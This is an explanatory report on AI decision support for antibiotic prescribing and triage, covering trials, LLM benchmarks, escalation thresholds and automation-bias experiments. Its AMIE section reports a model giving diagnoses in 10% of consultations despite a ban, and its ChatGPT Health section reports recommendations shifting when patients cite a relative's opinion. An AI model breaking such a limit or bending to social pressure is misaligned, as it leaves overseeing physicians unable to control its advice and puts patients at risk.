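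Kulinkina and colleagues suspect that the first 16 centers had sicker patients, noting that admissions at the other 16 did not clearly differ before and after those centers adopted the program. That comparison left out children whose visits clinicians had not completed in the software. When it included every child with follow-up, admissions at the same centers rose from 1.05% to 1.47%, an adjusted increase of 32% (95% confidence interval 1% to 73%). A difference between the two groups of centers cannot explain this rise, though a change in season or in the illnesses going around might.

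More admissions may be a benefit, because clinicians using ePOCT+ identified a severe illness in 12% to 13% of children, compared with less than 1% under usual care, and some of those children belonged in a hospital. Admissions two or more days after the visit are more worrying, because they could mean a child got worse without treatment. In the main comparison, these were also more common with ePOCT+ (0.74%, compared with 0.39% under usual care). Most children who went to the hospital later without a referral had recovered or improved within a week, and the proportion was about the same whether or not they had initially received an antibiotic.

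Clinicians rejected about a quarter of the program's proposed diagnoses. They rarely rejected an antibiotic it recommended, but about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were ones it had not recommended. Without these additions, the Rwandan prescribing rate would have been roughly 18% instead of 24.5%. Kulinkina and colleagues attribute most of the additions to habit and think better supervision could reduce them. Some may have gone to children with a bacterial infection that the rules missed, but the study cannot show how many.

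### An algorithm for urinary infections

Machine learning work has mostly addressed which drug to prescribe. *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection* (Howard, Green and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that ranks 13 antibiotics for patients a clinician has already decided to treat. Its models, trained on hospital records from Boston, predict whether each drug would work against the patient's bacteria and how likely the patient is to have side effects or a *C. difficile* infection.

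The researchers also asked 49 British clinicians to rank imaginary antibiotics with different properties, such as toxicity or the availability of a tablet. They used these rankings to decide how much each property should count. The system gives each drug a value *U* for each patient:

*U* = *p*(*O* + *C* + *S*)

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the drug works against the bacteria. *O* is higher when side effects are less likely, and *C* is higher for drugs with properties the clinicians preferred. *S* is a bonus for drugs that can be given directly into a vein. The system multiplies this bonus by *e*^*a*, where *a* is the severity of the illness from 0 to 3, so the bonus is about 20 times as large for the sickest patients as for the least sick.

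In an invented example, a drug that comes only as a tablet has an 80% chance of working and *O* + *C* = 8, so its value is 6.4 however sick the patient is. A second drug, which has an intravenous form, has a 95% chance of working, *O* + *C* = 4 and a basic bonus of 0.5. Its value is 4.3 at severity 0 and 5.1 at severity 1, so the system recommends the tablet. At severity 2 its value rises to 7.3, and the system recommends the second drug.

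This system cannot prevent an unnecessary antibiotic because it always recommends the drug with the highest score. None of the formula's terms can be negative, so no drug can score below zero, even when the harms of treatment outweigh the benefits. Howard and colleagues say they lacked the data to model the decision whether to treat.

Researchers tested the system on the records of 336 emergency patients in Boston. Its choice would have worked against the patient's bacteria in 83.6% of cases, compared with 79.5% for the drugs clinicians had prescribed, a difference that could be due to chance. The system's main advantage was that it more often chose a drug that would have worked and belonged to WHO's "Access" group. It did so in 75.6% of cases, compared with 11.9% for the clinicians.

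The system chose a drug that would have worked and had an intravenous form in 31.2% of cases, compared with 65.8% for the clinicians. Several drugs come in both intravenous and tablet form, and the comparison counted them as intravenous even if a patient could have taken a tablet. The percentages therefore don't show how many patients would have received or did receive intravenous treatment.

Every patient in the test had bacteria in a urine culture and had already received an antibiotic. A third had no recorded symptom that might suggest a urinary infection, and almost half had no recorded diagnosis of one. Records are often incomplete, so some of these patients probably had an infection. But bacteria in the urine without symptoms usually need no treatment, and for such patients the best advice would have been not to prescribe an antibiotic.

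A drug that kills the bacteria in a laboratory may still fail in the patient. The system often chose nitrofurantoin, which works well in the bladder but poorly against a kidney infection. The main test did not distinguish between bladder and kidney infections, and Howard and colleagues suggest removing nitrofurantoin from the options when a clinician suspects a kidney infection. Nobody used the system to treat a patient, so the study has no results on recovery or side effects.

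### Language models

Early tests of language models on infections were discouraging. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, a systematic review, found 12 studies of antibiotic advice, in which the models agreed with specialists about half the time on average. In one study of 44 real patients, reviewers judged 64% of GPT-4's initial treatments appropriate and 16% of its recommendations potentially harmful. Some of the drugs it recommended would not have worked, and it sometimes failed to recommend removing the source of an infection. A study of 84 blood cultures found that 13% of the models' recommendations were harmful or inadequate, compared with 4% of the experts'.

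Newer models appear to do better, at least when researchers limit their options. Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, compared a model's choices with those of clinicians for 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital between 2020 and 2024. The patients had a median age of 72, and most had pneumonia. The model, which their preprint identifies as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, received local resistance data and a structured summary of each patient's first 24 hours, and had to choose from a fixed list of drugs.

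The researchers compared how often clinicians and the model chose three kinds of powerful antibiotic without a recorded reason. The three kinds were carbapenems, drugs against *Pseudomonas* bacteria, and drugs against MRSA, a resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. Accepted reasons included septic shock, mechanical ventilation and a recent hospital stay. For an MRSA drug, the record had to show that the patient had carried MRSA before. Clinicians chose one of these drugs without an accepted reason in 17.0% of admissions, and the model did so in 4.9%.

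This comparison favored the model in two ways. A doctor may have chosen a stronger drug because a patient looked gravely ill, but the researchers assumed that any reason missing from the record did not exist. The summary also covered a full day, so it could include information that emerged after the doctor prescribed. The preprint acknowledges both problems and suggests that language models default to standard guideline choices when a summary shows no special risk, which would score well under these rules whether or not the choice suited the patient.

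The researchers also checked the choices against laboratory results, which depends less on the rules. For 158 admissions, they could tell whether each choice was active against the bacteria that grew. The model's choice was active in 110 cases (70%) and the clinicians' in 97 (61%). In 23 cases only the model's choice was active, and in 10 only the clinicians' was. The model did better overall, but replacing the clinicians with it would have given those 10 patients a drug that did not work against their bacteria. Doctors had taken cultures from all of these patients, so the result may not hold for the others.

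The study provides almost no evidence about whether to prescribe, because the researchers included only patients who had received antibiotics. They excluded 262 admissions because the patient had received none in the first 24 hours. The model appeared restrained in the strength of the drugs it chose, but it recommended no antibiotic in only five of the 493 cases. The researchers would have had to include some of the 262 excluded admissions to learn whether the model would also have treated patients who needed no antibiotics.

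According to Drug Topics' *Large Language Models Support Antimicrobial Stewardship Pharmacy Services* (2026), Chinese researchers asked three models, DeepSeek, DouBao and Qwen, to review 20 real prescriptions known to be faulty. The models scored an average of 92.3 out of 100 and were especially good at noticing when an antibiotic had no matching diagnosis. They had averaged 86 on an exam about national guidelines, but were weaker on rules specific to one hospital.

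Since all 20 prescriptions were faulty, the test could not measure how often the models would wrongly flag a good one. If 280 of 1,000 antibiotic prescriptions were unnecessary, a model that flagged 90% of those and 20% of the necessary ones would raise 396 alerts, of which 144 (36%) would be false. A pharmacist reviewing the alerts might tolerate that many false ones, but software that automatically blocked every flagged prescription would deny treatment to 144 patients who needed it.

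Checking a drug against the recorded diagnosis also misses any antibiotic prescribed because of a wrong diagnosis. The same limit applied to the telemedicine visits. The models could still help a pharmacist find obvious mistakes, the role Drug Topics describes.

### How advice changes prescribers' decisions

Researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere studied how AI advice affects antibiotic decisions by asking 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals whether invented patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to tablets. The clinicians received advice from an AI system for some of the decisions. CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports that the advice made little difference in most cases and that clinicians were able to ignore incorrect recommendations.

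The exception was advice not to switch, which clinicians were significantly more likely to follow. Many had said in interviews that they were cautious about antibiotics when uncertain, and this advice supported their caution. If the same tendency holds when doctors decide whether to prescribe, advice to treat may influence them more than advice to wait. Software whose advice was equally accurate in both cases could then increase antibiotic use. This is speculative, because the experiment only tested decisions about how to give antibiotics to patients already receiving them.

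Clinicians in the experiment opened the system's explanations in only 9% of cases where they were available, although FDA's exemption for decision-support software depends on a professional being able to check the basis of a recommendation. CAMO-Net sees the results as evidence against automation bias, but the 42 volunteers were judging invented cases and may have been more careful than doctors on a busy ward. Because the cases were invented, the experiment could not measure recovery.

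### Agreement with experts and patients' outcomes

Researchers often compare software's advice with that of experts because they can do it quickly, using old records and putting nobody at risk. This is a sensible way to reject a bad system, but it is much weaker evidence that a system is safe. Software can match the experts when their choice is poor for the patient, and it can recommend good care that they did not choose.

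Low agreement with clinicians does not prove that the software is wrong, because several antibiotics may be reasonable for the same pneumonia and two specialists may choose differently. In Bucharest, the model and the clinicians chose no drug in common in 70% of admissions, but their choices received the same penalty score under the researchers' rules in 81%.

Software can agree closely with experts and still be wrong, because the experts may make the same mistakes. The CDC estimates that at least 28% of antibiotic prescriptions in the United States are unnecessary, and software that matched American prescribers perfectly would reproduce them. This matters for Utah's pilots, which use agreement with physicians as a main test of whether to reduce review.

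Following patients can reveal harms that reviewers of a record cannot see, such as an allergic reaction or a worsening infection. But recovery alone is a poor test of an antibiotic decision, since a clinic that gave everyone antibiotics could have a very low failure rate. The Tanzanian trial measured both prescribing and clinical failure, and found far fewer antibiotic prescriptions with no increase in failure. It did not measure resistance, which would require bacterial samples from the wider community over a longer period.

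### Testing antibiotics without review

ePOCT+ might seem to support letting software prescribe, since its rules did better than clinicians' usual habits. But the clinicians did essential work in those trials. They examined the children, ran the tests and entered the findings. An app that relied on a parent's answers could contain exactly the same rules and perform much worse, because a parent may not recognize labored breathing and is unlikely to have a CRP test at home.

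The clinicians could also correct the program. Suppose it makes a dangerous error in a share *e* of cases, and clinicians catch a share *c* of those errors. The share of cases that end in harm is then *e*(1 − *c*). If that share is one in 1,000, the program may make one error in 1,000 cases and the clinicians catch none, or it may make one in 100 and they catch 90%. Removing the clinicians would change nothing in the first situation but increase harm tenfold in the second. A trial that measures only the combined performance of the program and clinicians cannot show which situation is the real one.

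Antonie and colleagues propose to start testing language models with a silent trial, in which the software makes recommendations about current patients but clinicians do not see the recommendations. This would remove the advantage of hindsight if researchers recorded each recommendation when the clinician had to decide. To test whether the software can advise against antibiotics, the trial should include everyone who comes in with a possible infection, even those whom clinicians send home without a drug. Researchers could then examine the cases where the software and clinicians disagreed and follow the patients. They still would not know what would have happened to a patient if the clinician had followed the software's recommendation.

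As the next stage, Antonie and colleagues propose a randomized trial of clinicians with and without the software's advice, like the one Tan and colleagues ran with ePOCT+. Neither stage tests software that acts alone. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign patients to one of two versions of the same service, one in which the software issued or refused the antibiotic by itself and one in which a clinician had to approve each decision first. Both groups would need the same questions, tests and formulary, so that any difference came from the clinician's review. A third group receiving usual care would show whether either version was an improvement.

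The main outcomes would be unnecessary antibiotics and clinical failure, with limits set before the trial. Researchers independent of the company should contact every patient without knowing the patient's group, as the telephone callers did in Tanzania. They should also check hospital records for missed serious illness, allergic reactions and *C. difficile* infections. An independent committee could stop the trial early if patients in the unreviewed group suffered more harm.

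Such a trial would have to be large. Tan and colleagues calculated that they needed 17,100 patients in each group to rule out a 30% relative increase in clinical failure from an expected rate of 3%. Later hospital admissions were rarer in their trial, at about 0.4%, and ruling out the same relative increase for an event that rare would take roughly 50,000 patients in each group, even if patients were randomized individually. A company could start with a smaller trial in a low-risk group, such as women with uncomplicated bladder infections, but the result would apply only to that group and to the version of the software tested.

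## How triage software decides which cases go to a physician

Software that approves some prescriptions by itself must identify the requests that a clinician should handle. This is a form of triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care and what kind they need. Under-triage sends a patient to less care than she needs, as when an app issues an antibiotic to a woman whose infection has reached her kidneys. Over-triage sends a patient to more care than she needs, such as a physician's review of a request that had nothing wrong with it.

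Utah's pilots use several checks, and a request that fails any of them goes to a clinician. A sensible order is to check eligibility, then hard stops, then data quality, then the software's confidence. The patient should be able to ask for a person at any point.

### The layers of a routing protocol

Eligibility limits determine whether an app may treat a patient at all. They restrict a service to the ages, conditions and drugs it was designed for. English pharmacists, for example, treat urinary infections only in women aged 16 to 64. These limits keep out patients whose illness is likely to be complicated, but they depend on the patient choosing the right complaint. A yeast infection, like a urinary infection, can cause burning during urination, so a woman who has one may select "urinary infection" and be assessed for the wrong disease.

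The software next checks for hard stops, such as shaking chills, pain under the ribs or an allergy to the drug, which should block approval however ordinary the rest of the case looks. A hard stop fails if the patient doesn't mention the symptom or the developer left it off the list. It can also fail if the software has to recognize danger in the patient's own words, because a language model may not interpret the same sentence the same way every time, whereas comparing a drug's name with a formulary always gives the same result.

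Such a safeguard can be erratic, as it was in ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave the tool an invented case of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner linking to a suicide hotline appeared in all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 that added normal laboratory results, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide.

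The software must also check for missing and conflicting data. If the woman says she takes no other drugs but her pharmacy record lists three, the app can ask her again or send the request to a physician. This check fails when the software assumes that missing information means there is no problem. A blank allergy field may mean that she has no allergies or that nobody asked. The check also can't detect a false answer if the software has nothing to compare it with. At a virtual clinic in Los Angeles, some patients later told the physician something different from what they had told the software, including about shortness of breath.

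A model can also estimate the probability that its recommendation is wrong, and the service can escalate any request for which that probability exceeds a chosen limit. This can catch unusual combinations of symptoms that nobody wrote a rule for. Like the low-confidence rule in Nolla's acne app, it does not catch errors that the software makes with high confidence.

Developers sometimes run the same case twice and escalate it to a physician if the answers differ, using consistency as a substitute for confidence. This check misses a mistake if the model makes it both times. Harada (2026), in *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, tested a commercial model on Japanese descriptions of symptoms. The model continued to under-triage cases with warning signs even at settings that made its answers more reproducible.

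Finally, the patient can ask for a person. This helps when she knows something the questions didn't cover, or can see that the software has misinterpreted what she said. It offers little protection to a patient who doesn't know anything is wrong. It also does little to prevent unnecessary antibiotics, because a patient who is about to get the drug she wanted has no reason to ask for a second opinion.

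Adding layers of checks helps less if they miss the same dangerous requests. If two layers each miss 10% of dangerous requests, only 1% get past both when their failures are unrelated, but up to 10% may get past when both rely on the same false answer. For example, a woman who denies having a fever because she wants the antibiotic avoids the hard stop, creates no conflict in the data and appears to be an easy case for the model. Each layer also stops some safe requests. Five layers that each wrongly stop 5% of safe requests, independently, would together stop about 23%.

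### Where to set the threshold

The confidence layer needs a number above which a request goes to a physician. Let *p* be the probability that approving the request would be an error, *C* the cost of a wrong approval and *R* the cost of a review. Approving without review has an expected cost of *pC*. Reviewing costs *R* whether or not there was an error and, in the simplest case, prevents the error. Review is therefore worthwhile when *pC* is greater than *R*, or:

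*p* > *R*/*C*

The cost of a wrong approval includes the harm to the patient and the expense of treating it. The cost of a review includes the physician's time and any harm from the delay. The dollar figures in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that an average wrong renewal of a blood-pressure drug costs more than an average unnecessary course of antibiotics, and that an antibiotic request takes longer to review than a renewal.

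| Request | Review (*R*) | Wrong approval (*C*) | Send to a physician above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine blood-pressure renewal | $5 | $500 | 1% |
| Antibiotic, counting harm to the patient only | $10 | $50 | 20% |
| Antibiotic, also counting $75 of harm to others | $10 | $125 | 8% |

If the service counts only harm to the patient, the antibiotic gets a much looser threshold than the blood-pressure tablet, because a short unnecessary course usually does the patient little harm. Adding a term *E* for the harm that resistance does to other people lowers the threshold from *R*/*C* to *R*/(*C* + *E*). Suppose the software estimates a 12% chance that the woman with burning urination has no bacterial infection. It would approve her request under the 20% threshold, which omits *E*, and send it to a physician under the 8% threshold, which includes it. Nobody knows the value of *E* for a single course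 of antibiotics, but leaving it out is the same as setting it to zero.

When a request can go wrong in more than one way, the service should add up the expected costs. For this woman, the 12% chance of an unnecessary antibiotic has an expected cost of $6, counting only harm to her. A 0.3% chance of an unnoticed kidney infection, at an average cost of $2,000, adds another $6. The total of $12 exceeds the $10 cost of a review, so a physician should see the request even if the service ignores resistance. The service therefore needs to estimate more than whether the patient needs the antibiotic.

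The most important assumption is that the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the software gives each of 10,000 renewals a 0.5% chance of being wrong and approves them all. If the estimate is right, there will be 50 errors costing $25,000, which is less than the $50,000 it would cost to review them all. But if the true rate is 3%, there will be 300 errors costing $150,000, three times the cost of reviewing them all. The company can learn the true rate only by having someone check a random sample of the approved requests, because reviewing the escalated ones doesn't show how many approvals were wrong.

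The formula also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If a physician catches only a share *c* of the errors, the threshold rises to *R*/(*cC*). In the earlier example of sore throats treated without a test, 77% of the antibiotic courses were unnecessary, but a physician reading the same symptom answers could rarely tell which ones. If the physician caught 5% of those errors, the threshold would be $10 / (0.05 × $125), or 160%. No probability can be that high, so review would never be worth its cost, and the money would be better spent on a throat swab. Review is worth even less if the physician also refuses good requests.

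A company may choose a higher threshold because it pays for the review but not for all of the harm. If it expects to bear only $50 of the $500 cost of a wrong renewal, its threshold is 10%, ten times the one in the table. It bears almost none of the cost of antibiotic resistance. Regulators therefore have a reason to set the threshold themselves, or at least to require companies to publish the costs they assumed.

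### Under-triage, over-triage and overall accuracy

For a given model and set of questions, a lower threshold reduces under-triage and increases over-triage. In this invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients have a serious problem that a physician should see:

| Threshold | Sent to a physician | Serious cases missed | Patients routed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3,068 | 2 | 70.3% |
| Medium | 1,080 | 10 | 90.0% |
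| High | 367 | 30 | 96.7% |
| Never escalate | 0 | 100 | 99.0% |

Overall accuracy rises as the system misses more serious cases, because almost all of the patients are well enough for automated care. A system can score 99% while missing every serious case. A better measure is the cost of catching each additional serious case. Moving from the medium to the low threshold adds 1,988 reviews and catches eight more serious cases, or about 249 reviews for each one. At $5 a review, the low threshold is worthwhile if missing a serious case costs more than about $1,240.

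A well-chosen threshold can send physicians many requests that turn out to be fine. If the software escalates every request with at least a 1% chance of a problem, about 99 of every 100 requests just above that threshold will be fine. Physicians called 31% of Doctronic's escalations overly cautious, but that figure alone does not show that the company should escalate less.

A system can have low overall accuracy without being dangerous. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* reports that three models classified only 70% to 80% of cases correctly, but never sent a high-risk patient home without urgent evaluation. Most of their errors were over-triage.

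Published error rates are hard to compare because researchers define errors differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The study with the 2% rate may have counted under-triage only when it could have caused harm. None of the studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, though the study with the 2% rate covered only 581 assessments.

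Nurses and physicians also disagree about triage. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses gave children the same urgency level as physicians in 53.1% of cases. ChatGPT 4o matched the physicians in 76.1% and Grok 3 in 47.0%. These figures don't measure what happened to the children.

### K Health's software at Cedars-Sinai

The best evidence on software that withholds advice when it is unsure comes from Cedars-Sinai Connect, a virtual clinic in Los Angeles. Patients answer an average of 25 questions in about five minutes in a chat run by K Health's software. The software combines the answers with the patient's health record and suggests diagnoses, drugs, tests and referrals. Every patient can then see a physician by video, and the physician makes the decisions.

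The software estimates the probability that the patient needs an emergency department. If the probability is in a middle range, the software suggests that the physician consider an emergency referral and withholds all other advice. This rule is based on uncertainty about urgency, not about the drug. For example, a patient who clearly doesn't need an emergency department may still have an infection that could be viral or bacterial.

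*Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues, *Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025) examined a month of visits in the summer of 2024. The researchers started with 1,023 visits and kept the 733 for respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms, because earlier work had found the software accurate for these. Of those visits, 639 had complete records. The software withheld its advice in 133 of them, or 21%. The researchers excluded these and another 45 visits handled by clinicians who were not physicians, then analyzed the remaining 461.

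The software's advice matched the physician's diagnosis and every part of the treatment in 57% of these visits. Experienced physicians then rated both sets of decisions in every visit where the two differed and in a sample of the rest. After weighting for the sampling, they rated the software's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 67.1%. They rated the software's advice potentially harmful in 2.8% of visits and the physicians' decisions in 4.6%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

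| Visits | Software rated better | Physician rated better |
|---|---|---|
| All | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Urinary symptoms | 40.8% | 9.2% |
| Respiratory symptoms | 15.9% | 11.7% |

The software's advantage was largest for urinary symptoms. When reviewers preferred the software and considered at least one of the decisions poor, the most common reason was that the physician had treated without good grounds or skipped a useful test, such as a urine culture for a patient with repeated infections. Some physicians also prescribed antibiotics for viral illnesses. The physicians did better when a patient's story changed between the chat and the video visit, and they avoided some unnecessary emergency referrals. Both the software and the physicians missed warning signs. In one case, the software missed a history of heart failure in a patient who coughed at night and was short of breath lying down.

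These results favor decision support but do not show that the software could safely act alone. The errors behind the 2.8% figure all occurred in visits where the software was confident enough to give advice. In roughly two-thirds of them, reviewers also considered the physician's decision potentially harmful, though that is only about eight visits. Physician review is not a reliable safeguard if the same cases mislead both the physician and the software.

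The ratings may also favor the software. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped review the cases. The reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the software. In 116 of the 284 visits they rated, the first two reviewers disagreed substantially and a third was needed. Nobody followed the patients to see how they did. The physicians had to scroll down to see the software's advice, and how often they looked at it is unknown.

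### Google's guardrailed AMIE

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version that takes the history but is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or a treatment plan. It writes a note and a draft message for a physician, who can edit them and send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. Every case goes to a physician, so the system doesn't need a threshold for escalation.

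The ban on advice is itself a hard stop. Instructing the interviewing model not to give advice was not enough, because a patient may press for a diagnosis and a model trained to be helpful may give one. A second AI component therefore checks each message before the patient sees it and can revise it up to three times. The system still gave individual advice in 10% of 60 simulated consultations, compared with 8.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants working under the same ban and 28.3% for early-career physicians. A 10% failure rate may be tolerable for premature remarks about a diagnosis, but it would be much too high for keeping excluded drugs from reaching a pharmacy, a rule that ordinary code can enforce.

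AMIE's questions covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. They still left out more than a third, and a physician who reads the note later can't tell from it how the patient would have answered the missing questions. The physician can contact the patient to ask, but must first notice that the questions are missing.

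Overseeing physicians approved AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of cases. They spent about 40% less time than physicians in an earlier study had spent on full text consultations. Independent physicians judged that the overseers' edits improved the diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and made them worse in 21.7%. The study used actors, and its clinicians worked in an unfamiliar way, so it probably underestimates how well they would do in their own clinics.

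Researchers have since tried AMIE with real patients at one hospital. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), patients chatted with it up to five days before a planned urgent care visit while a physician watched live. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat for a preset safety reason, though they corrected or added to up to six chats. With no stops in 98 chats, the true rate of such stops could be as high as about 3%. The study had no comparison group. Because the patients already had appointments, it provides little evidence about people who contact a service in an emergency.

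### ChatGPT Health and the dispute over its emergencies

Patients can use ChatGPT Health without a clinician who could correct its triage. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it two days after launch with 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex. For each version, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to an emergency department. Three physicians had already agreed on the right answers.

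In cases with a single right answer, the tool chose correctly 93.0% of the time when the patient needed a doctor within weeks, and 76.9% of the time when the patient needed one within two days. It did much worse at the extremes, recommending more care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases (64.8%) and less urgent care than needed in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%). If 1% of patients had an emergency, correcting all the emergency errors would raise overall accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

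The tool's recommendation also changed in 13.3% of borderline cases when the patient mentioned a friend's or relative's opinion, such as that the problem was nothing serious, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Most of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable, but a routing system should not give much weight to these opinions.

The 51.6% error rate comes from 64 responses to only four written cases, two describing an asthma attack and two describing diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous buildup of acids in the blood. The asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, the tool did not under-triage in any response. The study therefore found a weakness on particular cases, but it cannot show that ChatGPT Health misses half of all emergencies.

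OpenAI objected that the test did not allow follow-up questions, which the tool is meant to ask, according to DHInsights. The researchers replied that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than the written cases did, so performance was unlikely to improve. Both points are reasonable, since a real patient may leave out an important symptom and a good follow-up question may bring it out.

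Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, repeated the test on six other models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept the medical facts the same and changed how the patient wrote and how the model had to answer. The results for the four emergency cases varied greatly:

| Patient's message | Model's answer | Under-triage |
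|---|---|---|
| Original wording | One of four levels, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten in a patient's voice | One letter only | 21% |

Every under-triaged free-text answer fell in the 24-to-48-hour category. Many told the patient to get care the same day and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a blood-glucose reading was high. The researchers had two of the six tested models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, assign each free-text answer to one of the four levels, and told them to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditional advice. A physician who audited some of the answers also disagreed that the asthma patient needed an emergency department immediately.

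This criticism shows that one percentage cannot describe how safe a model is, but it does not show that the models are safe. All six models sometimes under-triaged the asthma case that listed only symptoms, unless the auditing physician is right that the original answer was wrong. Conditional advice also works only if the patient takes the measurement, understands the result and acts on it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models directly rather than ChatGPT Health, and they acknowledge that changing the format may have changed the models' advice as well as its score.

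A forced choice is more realistic for prescribing software than for a health chatbot. Software that handles an antibiotic request must eventually approve it, refuse it or send it to someone, and a pharmacy cannot fill a conditional order such as "approve unless you have a fever". But the software should be able to ask about the fever before it chooses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose testing this with prepared patient answers, so that a model can ask questions before researchers score its decision.

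### Results for newer models

Newer models still under-triage some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested three consumer chatbots in July 2026 on 150 respiratory questions, split equally among low-risk, moderate-risk and emergency cases. The researchers asked each question twice, several days apart, and respiratory physicians rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

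| Model | Acceptable answers | Under-triage, all questions | Under-triage, emergencies | Consistent when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 88.0% | 4.7% | 8.0% | 94.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.3% | 9.3% | 16.0% | 89.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 74.0% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 84.7% |

For every model, the under-triage rate for emergencies was well above the rate for all questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four of 50 emergencies (8%), so its true rate on similar questions could be from about 2% to 19%. This rate can't be compared directly with ChatGPT Health's 51.6%, because the emergencies were different and the newer models could answer in their own words. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these models should not decide emergency triage by themselves. They tested general chatbots, without the hard stops and medical records that a prescribing service could add.

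The inconsistent answers create a problem for routing even when one of the two is right. A patient who doesn't want to go to the hospital could start a new chat and get less urgent advice. A prescribing service could prevent this by linking repeated requests from the same patient and acting on the more urgent recommendation until a clinician has reviewed both.

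## Whether reviewing clinicians catch the software's errors

Sending a request to a physician protects the patient only if the physician notices what is wrong with it. Utah's agreement rates don't measure how often that happens, because a reviewer who overlooks a mistake also records agreement. Researchers can measure it by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how many follow it.

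### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half of the physicians received error-free suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

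Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

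Physicians did not reliably reject wrong advice after 20 hours of training. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether the flawed suggestions were worse than no suggestions.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% without it to 82.6% with it. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Physicians resisted 92% of wrong advice that had no supporting citation, but only 35% of wrong advice that had one. The advice with citations may also have been more convincing in other ways. Still, citations meant to help physicians check a recommendation may instead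 persuade them to accept it without checking.

*From model failure to system harm* describes a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing them image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce this loss.

Experience helps clinicians catch the software's errors, but it doesn't help enough. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

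| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

A physician who has approved several hundred correct renewals in a row has had a much longer period of trust-building than those radiologists.

Physicians sometimes make the same error as the software without seeing its answer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) covered 260 voice consultations between 13 Spanish family physicians and simulated patients. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the physicians' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if they could not. The difference could be due to chance, and one author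 is affiliated with the software's maker. As at Cedars-Sinai, some cases misled both the physician and the software, and hiding the software's answer would not help with those.

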